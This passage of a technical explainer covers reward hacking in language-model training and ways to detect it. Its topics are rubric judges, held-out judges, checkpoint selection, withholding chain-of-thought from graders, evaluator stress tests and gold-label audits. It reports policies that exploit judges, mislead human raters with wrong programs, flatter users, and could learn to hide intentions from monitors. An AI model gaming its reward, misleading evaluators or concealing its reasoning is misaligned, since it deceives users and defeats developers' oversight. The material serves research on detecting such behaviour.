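| New credits that all three rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in quality judged without the rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in quality judged without the rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

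The stronger judge made about one seventh as many of these errors, but the mix of errors was almost the same. Both judges passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points the answer only implied, and accepted a related point in place of the required one. A stronger judge therefore gives the policy fewer chances to exploit the same weaknesses, and pairing it with a weaker judge might add little variety. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

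Even the strong judge missed a decline in quality. On the medical questions, the three held-out judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% depended on whether its claims were true or it avoided something undesirable.

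So three judges from different companies made the same error because they had been given the same instruction. The external benchmark HealthBench did not reveal this decline either. It also grades by rubric, with 76% of the weight on what an answer contains, and the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving on it at the end of training. Changing the question exposed the problem immediately, whereas adding a fourth judge with the same rubric would probably not have helped.

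The judges without a rubric may have their own biases, such as a preference for short answers. But the number of incorrect claims, which was counted separately, rose as the answers grew longer, which suggests the decline was real. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

A held-out test can also favour the wrong policy. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the policy that learned self-praise on the instruction-following data scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, while a policy trained without the planted flaw scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the habits learned from a flawed reward can match the preferences of the judge in such a test.

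They also tried to detect hacking without a second judge. An AI agent read the training logs, compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what the policy was exploiting and searched for the step where the exploitation began. The best version caught all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three. The agent looks for changes over time, so in principle it could notice a habit that every judge rewards. But all six runs contained hacking, so these results do not show how often it would raise a false alarm.

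### Choosing checkpoints by a held-out source

During training, developers save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*. If they keep the checkpoint that a held-out source scores highest, they are running best-of-K on policies instead of answers. That checkpoint's score is probably too high, for the same reason as in the search bound.

Part of the excess is luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, but their scores vary randomly with the choice of test prompts, with a standard deviation of half a point. On average, the highest score will be about 0.9 points too high. Testing that checkpoint on new prompts removes this part of the excess. But a checkpoint may also score highest because it exploits a weakness of the held-out source, in which case it will score just as well on the new prompts.

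Using the held-out source once to pick a checkpoint does little harm, because picking one of 20 conveys at most 4.3 bits of information about the source, while a training source influences the policy through every answer it scores. The effect builds up when a team tries 50 versions of its training method and saves 20 checkpoints from each. The team then uses the held-out source to choose among 1,000 policies and bases its next experiments on the ones that score best. After enough rounds, the source is part of the training process even though its score was never included in a reward.

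Still, a held-out source is a much better guide than the training score. In the runs with the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, while the held-out judges' score had peaked midway through. A developer can use the held-out judges to decide when to stop training, but then needs another source to measure the result.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training without a held-out judge. The policy answers each of 300 prompts ten times with the rubric in view. The researchers then compare each answer's probability given the prompt and rubric with its probability given the prompt alone. The two probabilities get closer as the policy learns to give the same answers without seeing the rubric. This measure followed the held-out judges' score closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97)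 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. But it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so I don't expect it to reveal that the rubric is bad.

### Refreshing and withholding sources

Replacing a source removes the reward for exploiting its weaknesses only to the extent that the new source doesn't share them. Picking one of J existing sources at random for each answer gives the same expected reward as averaging all J, so it protects against exploitation less than it might seem to.

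Withholding a source means keeping its judgment, or the evidence it relies on, out of the reward. The main current example is the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitors that read this reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour. The reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned in training not to show in its answers.

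OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors. A grader that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could teach a model to misbehave while leaving its intentions out of its reasoning.

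This protection is incomplete because rewarding an answer also indirectly reinforces the reasoning that produced it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use did not appear to make models' reasoning meaningfully less useful to monitors. More training could still make it less useful.

Developers also have to make sure that the source stays withheld. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for accidentally letting the chain of thought influence training, and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this. But OpenAI has also reported such accidents. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects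 that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. These accidents may have done little damage, but they show that a withheld source can influence training without anyone noticing at the time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and measures monitorability during training and before deployment. Developers can also end up selecting models based on those measurements. If they repeatedly discard models whose reasoning looks suspicious, they may end up choosing one that hides its intentions well.

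### Testing the output instead of adding a source

A developer can also rewrite an output and see whether the same judge changes its score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, call this the Evaluator Stress Test. For language models, it works as follows:

1. Make five versions of the answer that change only its format, for example by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points.
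2. Make five versions that keep the format and change the content, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information.
3. Calculate the average fall in the judge's score for the format changes, Δ_format, and for the content changes, Δ_content.
4. Flag the answer if Δ_format/(Δ_format + Δ_content) exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6.

In one of the paper's examples, a clear and concise summary lost 0.08 points from the format changes and 0.15 from the content changes. The ratio is 0.35, so the test does not flag the summary. In another, a repetitive answer full of bullet points lost 0.31 points when its format changed and gained 0.12 when its content changed. The ratio is about 1.6, so the test flags the answer, although the paper says the ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

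Unlike a cross-check, this test can detect a flaw that every judge shares. If all the judges overrate answers with headings, they agree about the original answer, but each gives a lower score once the headings are removed. The test avoids the identification limit by assuming that the format changes do not affect quality. People who checked samples of the rewritten answers considered 87% equivalent to the originals. Where headings help the reader, the test could penalise an improvement.

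Akter and colleagues combined the test with two other detectors, one that tracks whether the judge's scores are becoming less correlated with human scores and one that detects correct answers with invalid reasoning. On 1,200 human-labelled examples, they report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that exploited the judge) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploiting answers that the system flagged). These are also the figures for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The averages over all eight are about 72% and 76%, close to the 71.7% and 75.2% given elsewhere in the paper, so I would rely on the lower figures.

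Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was a useful signal in this experiment, but the full system did better. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, disagreement scored 0.687 and the full system scored 0.734. Without the stress test, the system scored 0.694, only slightly above disagreement.

About 17% of the examples involved exploitation. If only 1% of outputs did, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 11%. Most flags would then be false alarms, as with the disagreements in the previous section.

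The stress test alone catches few exploits that do not depend on format. It detected 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of answers that flattered the user by agreeing and 18% of fabricated citations. The detector that compares the judge with people caught 67% to 71% of the same answers, because it has an outside reference.

When the researchers used the detectors to trigger changes during training, such as a 20% lower score for answers that exploited format, people preferred the resulting model's answers 60.4% of the time, up from 52.1%. Such a penalty makes the stress test part of the reward, so the selection argument applies to it too. The penalty lowers the reward for exploiting format but not for stating a falsehood confidently. Akter and colleagues list adaptation over longer training among the difficulties of real deployment.

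## Auditing cheap feedback with expensive gold labels

Suppose a hurried rater, an AI judge and a carelessly written answer checker all accept the polished but wrong answer of 14. Because of the identification limit, comparing their matching scores cannot reveal the error. A mathematician who works through the problem would find it, because the correct answer is 4. An *audit* pays for this kind of careful judgment on a sample of outputs, because it is too expensive to collect for every output.

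### How an audit runs

1. Draw a sample of the current policy's outputs by a rule fixed in advance.
2. Have experts label the outputs without seeing the cheap scores or knowing which model wrote them.
3. Compare the two sets of scores to estimate the cheap source's average error and the share of outputs it overrates.
4. Correct the reported results, retrain the cheap source on the gold labels, or stop training the policy.

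To distinguish sway from bias that existed before training, a developer also has to audit the starting policy, preferably on the same prompts, and measure how much the error has grown.

### How many labels it takes

If a share p of outputs sway the cheap source, a random sample of n outputs contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

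| Share of outputs that sway the source | Gold labels for a 95% chance of seeing one | Expert time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

Wen and colleagues allowed their raters ten minutes for a short program, and a careful expert would often need longer. The table also assumes that the expert recognises every overrated output. An expert who misses half of them needs 598 labels instead of 299.

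An audit that finds no problems can still miss many. If a developer checks 299 outputs against gold labels and finds none that sway the source, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all outputs do. If the policy writes a million answers a day, that still allows almost 10,000 bad ones.

Measuring the rate takes far more labels than finding one example. If the true rate is 1%, estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 labels. Each audit needs about 2,300 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% between two audits. Most audits will therefore detect only large changes.

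### Random samples and disputed outputs

A developer can get more from gold labels by using them on outputs where the cheap sources disagree. Suppose that of 10,000 outputs, 80 sway one of two sources, so the sources disagree, and 20 sway both, so they agree. The sources also disagree on another 920 outputs for unrelated reasons, for a total of 1,000 disagreements. The developer can afford 500 gold labels.

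| How the 500 labels are spent | Expected finds that sway one source | Expected finds that sway both | Chance of finding any that sway both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 1 | 64% |
| All on disagreements | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 250 on disagreements, 250 on agreements | 20 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 100 on disagreements, 400 on agreements | 8 | 0.9 | 60% |

Targeting disagreements finds ten times as many source-specific errors as random sampling, but it never finds a shared error, however large the budget. So some of the labels have to go to outputs on which the sources agree. The split in the last row looks like a good compromise here, since it finds twice as many source-specific errors as random sampling and almost as many shared ones.

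A developer who mixes the two kinds of sampling has to weight the results. In the even split, each label on an agreement represents 36 outputs and each label on a disagreement represents four. If the audit finds 20 overrated outputs among the disagreements and one among the agreements, the estimate is 20 × 4 + 36 = 116 in 10,000, or about 1.2%. Without the weights, it would be 21 in 500, or 4.2%. Finding one more or one fewer error among the agreements would change the weighted estimate by almost a third.

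The advantage of targeting also depends on whether disagreement indicates error. Gleave and Irving found that labels for disputed comparisons improved their reward models no more than labels for random ones. Afrin and Shihab tested targeting in policy training. For each of three random seeds, they trained one copy of the policy on the prompts where reward models disagreed most and another on random prompts. The first copy scored 0.023 higher on average under a held-out reward model, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive. They used the reward models' own mean as the training labels, so the experiment did not test what expert labels on those prompts would have achieved.

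Sending doubtful cases to another AI judge costs less than sending them to an expert, but the second judge may make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this with decision models, classifier-like systems that return a probability for each permitted verdict. Passing their least certain verdicts to a small language-model judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off using the correct answers. The decision models tended to be less confident when they were wrong, but the gain was small largely because the language models were mostly wrong on the same cases.

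### Correcting an average

Gold labels can also correct a large set of cheap scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that starts with the average cheap score on many outputs and subtracts the average error measured on a few. Let f be the cheap score and Y the gold label. With N outputs that have only cheap scores and n others that have both,

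estimate = (average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − Y over the n outputs).

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N).

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and an expert labels another 400 that the judge has also scored.

| | Expert finds it correct | Expert finds it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 260 | 60 |
| Judge fails | 20 | 60 |

The judge wrongly passed 60 answers and wrongly failed 20, so it overstates accuracy by 40/400, or ten percentage points. The corrected estimate is 80% − 10% = 70%, with a margin of 4.3 points. The 400 gold labels alone would also have given 70%, with a margin of 4.5 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing. Later versions of the method take a weighted average of the two estimates. The best weights here reduce the margin to 3.9 points, about what 520 gold labels alone would give.

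A better judge helps much more. If the judge had wrongly passed only 24 of the 400 answers and wrongly failed 8, the original formula would give a margin of 2.9 points, about the same as 980 gold labels would give alone.

The correction makes no assumption about how the judge works, so it remains valid for a swayed judge. But it assumes that the labelled outputs come from the same distribution as the rest and that nobody used their gold labels to build the judge. Training breaks the first condition whenever it changes the policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one model may not hold for another, which makes comparisons between models less reliable than estimates for a single model. A developer who subtracts last month's ten points from this month's score assumes that the policy has not learned to sway the judge any further since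 then. Retraining the judge on the 400 labels breaks the second condition, so the next audit needs new labels.

Related methods model the judge's error rates directly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small gold set to calculate what share of outputs the judge should flag when the true failure rate is at its permitted limit. If the limit is 5% and the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good answers, it should flag 0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05, or 13.5%, of outputs at the limit. An audit would then test whether the observed share is below 13.5%. Weak judges need larger gold sets. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected score is reliably less biased than the raw one once the number of gold labels exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)², where q is the judge's accuracy on both right and wrong answers. This comes to about 3 labels for q = 0.9 and 110 for q =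 0.55, though an accurate estimate takes many more.

All these methods correct an average, which is useful for deciding whether the policy has improved. They do not fix the reward, because subtracting ten points from every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Changing what the policy learns requires retraining or replacing the judge.

### The limit at the frontier

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much any correction of this kind can save. They consider pass-or-fail scores, gold labels on a random sample, and methods that give the right answer on average without modelling how the judge treats particular prompts. For any such method, the cheap verdicts can make each gold label worth at most

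1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. Millions of cheap verdicts cannot raise this ceiling.

They then prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. This makes the ceiling 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of gold labels needed.

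It helps to compare the judge with a rubber stamp. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the gold label whenever the model is right. The theorem therefore applies to judges that agree with the gold labels no more often than a rubber stamp would. For a judge whose rejections are at least better than chance, the bound follows in a few steps:

1. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong and g the share that the judge rejects. Let a be the share of rejections that are justified and r the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.
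2. For pass-or-fail scores, ρ² = [(a − w)/(1 − w)] × [(r − g)/(1 − g)].
3. If the judge does no better than a rubber stamp, it rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so a is at most 1/2 and the first factor is also at most 1/2.
4. The second factor is at most 1, because r is at most 1.

The limit can apply even to a judge that looks excellent. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers along with 50 right ones. The judge agrees with the gold labels 95% of the time, but the squared correlation between its verdicts and those labels (ρ²) is 0.47. Each gold label combined with the judge's verdicts is therefore worth only 1.9 gold labels used alone.

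The theorem does not rule out a judge that is very useful for locating errors. In this example, an expert who read only the 100 rejected answers would find all 50 errors. The judge is much less useful for estimating how many errors there are, because the expert has to sample the other 900 answers to learn that the judge missed none.

The condition tends to hold for new models because developers want to know whether the latest model beats the previous best, which is often the judge. Even high agreement doesn't help much with that comparison. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of R can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 1 − R. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the AI judge agreed with experts 85% of the time. Without further assumptions, that rate guarantees the correct ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, and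 leading models often differ by one or two.

In their experiments, the value of a gold label stayed below 2 on MT-Bench. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it exceeded 2 only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The models tested are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

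Developers can exceed the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In a generalized version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of at most 4, instead of 2. A proof checker that almost never errs can reduce it far more. Choosing labels separately within groups of similar outputs might also help, although in the paper's experiments with frontier models it rarely more than halved the number of labels that ordinary grouped sampling would need. The limit is therefore most restrictive for the outputs that cross-checking is meant for, such as long arguments and research reports that no program can verify.

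### Choosing among answers to one prompt

An audit can also mislead if it doesn't measure how well the judge ranks answers to the same prompt. Best-of-K depends on that ranking, as do the common training methods that rescale rewards among answers to the same prompt. Developers often report the correlation between the judge's scores and gold labels across a whole dataset instead.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, and the dataset's reference scores served as gold labels.

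| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation among answers to the same prompt | 0.27 |
| Share of the possible gain from best-of-4 that the judge achieved | 21.0% |
| Prompts on which the judge picked the best answer | 31.6% |

Most of the overall correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. From these figures, we calculate that differences among answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation.

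Ties made the problem worse. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so two answers to a prompt received the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.74, even if the judge does well on the rest of the dataset.

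Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, raised the share of the possible gain it achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. That test used pairs, which are easier than sets of four, and included 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Under a stricter best-of-4 test, direct comparison did not always help.

These results affect how an audit should allocate its gold labels. A developer with 300 labels could label one answer to each of 300 prompts or four answers to each of 75. The first design covers more topics, but only the second can show whether the judge prefers a persuasive wrong answer to a plain right one.

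### An audit of human raters

Wen and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on human raters, using questions with known answers. For reading comprehension, three to five people without a time limit had established the correct choice. A program counted as correct if it passed the full test suite, which averaged 34 tests. They sampled 250 questions per task and had raters evaluate answers from the policy before and after training. The raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and did not know which version had written the answer.

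| Task and training reward | Rater error | Change in approval | Wrong answers that raters passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% to 48.2% | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% to 58.5% | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

According to the gold labels, correctness barely improved in any of the three. A developer who looked only at the training reward and the raters' approval would have seen both rise and concluded that the policy was getting better.

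Adding the raters' own tests would not have fixed this. After training, wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model also wrote less readable programs, which left raters more dependent on testing. Raters did not put in less effort, and on programming they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's answers.

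The sample was too small to measure the rise from 40.8% to 48.2% precisely. If we treat the two sets of 250 answers as independent, this 7.4-point rise has a margin of error of almost nine points. Comparing each rater's performance on the two versions gives stronger evidence. Error rose for 76% of raters in that setting and for 71% and 90% in the other two. Wen and colleagues report that all three increases are statistically significant, though the one for programming only barely is.

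The study's training results are in dispute. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one experiment, repeated it and found no evidence for the original claims. This substantially weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it does not refute the whole study, because they did not repeat the other settings.

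The criticism matters less for the audit method. Whatever produced those policies, raters approved more of their wrong answers, and a comparison with known answers revealed it. The policies had about 7 billion parameters and came from model families released in 2023, so the error rates are out of date. A developer has to run the audit on a current model to learn how easily that model sways its raters.

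### Errors in the gold labels

Experts make mistakes too, and an audit for rare errors is very sensitive to their mistakes. Suppose 1% of outputs are overrated and the expert recognises all of them, but also wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs. In a sample of 299, the expert will flag about nine outputs as overrated, but six of those will be good. Even if no outputs were overrated, the expert would still flag about six.

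A second expert who checks only the nine rejected outputs can remove most of the false alarms with little extra work, if the two experts' mistakes are independent. To find overrated outputs that the first expert passed, the second expert would also have to relabel a random sample of the passed outputs.

Many sets of gold labels contain more error than this. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), human annotators agreed with each other at 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess AI answers to executive decision tasks, acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. Sometimes a model produces some of the gold labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against them scored the other 39. An AI judge may agree with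 those 39 labels only because it shares the model's errors.

Random noise in the gold labels also makes a panel look more correlated than it is. Suppose the gold label is q + η, where q is true quality and η is the expert's error. Subtracting it from each source's score gives

e_j − η,

so the expert's error appears in every source's measured error. Disagreement among the sources does not change, because η cancels when we compare them with one another. The result looks exactly like shared error.

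The distortion can be large. Suppose four sources and a gold label all have independent errors with variance 1. Measured against the gold label, each source's error has variance 2, and any two of these errors have covariance 1, so their apparent correlation is 0.5. The effective-number formula then gives 1.6 independent sources, although there are four. Afrin and Shihab's estimate that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones could be too low for the same reason, since they measured errors against another reward model.

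They propose a correction that uses two gold references. The developer measures errors once against each reference and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the references' errors η₁ and η₂ are unrelated to each other and to the sources' errors, then

Cov(e_j − η₁, e_k − η₂) = Cov(e_j, e_k),

and the noise drops out. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 for the panel's mean error, a single noisy reference gave estimates of up to 1.626. Two references gave 0.623 at the same level of noise.

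These conditions are hard to meet. If two experts trained in the same way make the same mistakes, their shared error stays in the estimate and can make a sound panel look bad. The problem is worse if the polished page sways the experts as well as the cheap sources. The experts' inflated labels then cancel the sources' inflated scores, so the audit can show little or no error even when the panel is bad.

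Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge. When they compared two reward models from different families as references, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the two would often have disagreed about which open-ended answers a panel had overrated. An expert can reduce the risk of sway by solving the problem before reading the policy's answer, but only if they can solve it alone.

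A formal guarantee from two references needs a lot of data because it adds a safety margin to the estimated variance, and this margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of answer pairs. With 80 pairs, the margin was about 0.61, while the typical estimate was 0.017. Making the margin 36 times smaller, to match the estimate, would take about 36² × 80, or roughly 100,000 pairs. For school maths, a program can compare the answers with stored solutions at almost no cost. But an expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 200,000 answers in those pairs would need more than 33,000 hours. Because the margin allows for the worst case, a developer can get a useful estimate, though not a guarantee, from far fewer labels.

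### Damage between audits

Training continues while experts read. If a source becomes swayed just after one audit, the policy earns reward for swaying it until the next audit is complete. If sway is equally likely to begin at any time, the average delay until the next audit is complete is half the interval between audits plus the time the experts need.

Frequent small audits can reduce the delay without using more labels. Suppose the share of outputs that sway a source starts at 0.1% and doubles every 50 training steps. A developer has 300 gold labels for the next 300 steps and could use them all at the end or 50 at a time.

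| Step | Share of outputs that sway the source | Chance of having found one with 50 labels every 50 steps | Chance with 300 labels at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 10% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 26% | 0% |
| 150 | 0.8% | 50% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.6% | 78% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.2% | 96% | 0% |
| 300 | 6.4% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Both plans almost certainly find the problem by step 300, but the small audits have an even chance of finding it by step 150. By step 300, the policy has produced about nine times as many of these outputs as it had by step 150. This comparison assumes one confirmed example is enough to make the developer investigate. If the expert wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, an audit of 50 produces about one false alarm, so someone has to recheck every rejection quickly.

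Experts are also hard to recall at short notice. *EuroExec* notes that extending its evaluation to newer models gets harder with time because an organisation loses access to the experts who took part. A new group's labels would differ from the original group's, and the developer could mistake those differences for a change in the policy.

If an audit during training finds that the system has swayed a feedback source, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, repair the source and repeat the lost steps, which takes mainly time and computation. After release, the problem also affects other people. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT‑4o within days of the April 2025 update, but by then users had already received flattering replies, and some may have acted on them. For an irreversible action, such as making a payment or deleting a database, a gold label helps only if the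 expert gives it before the system acts.
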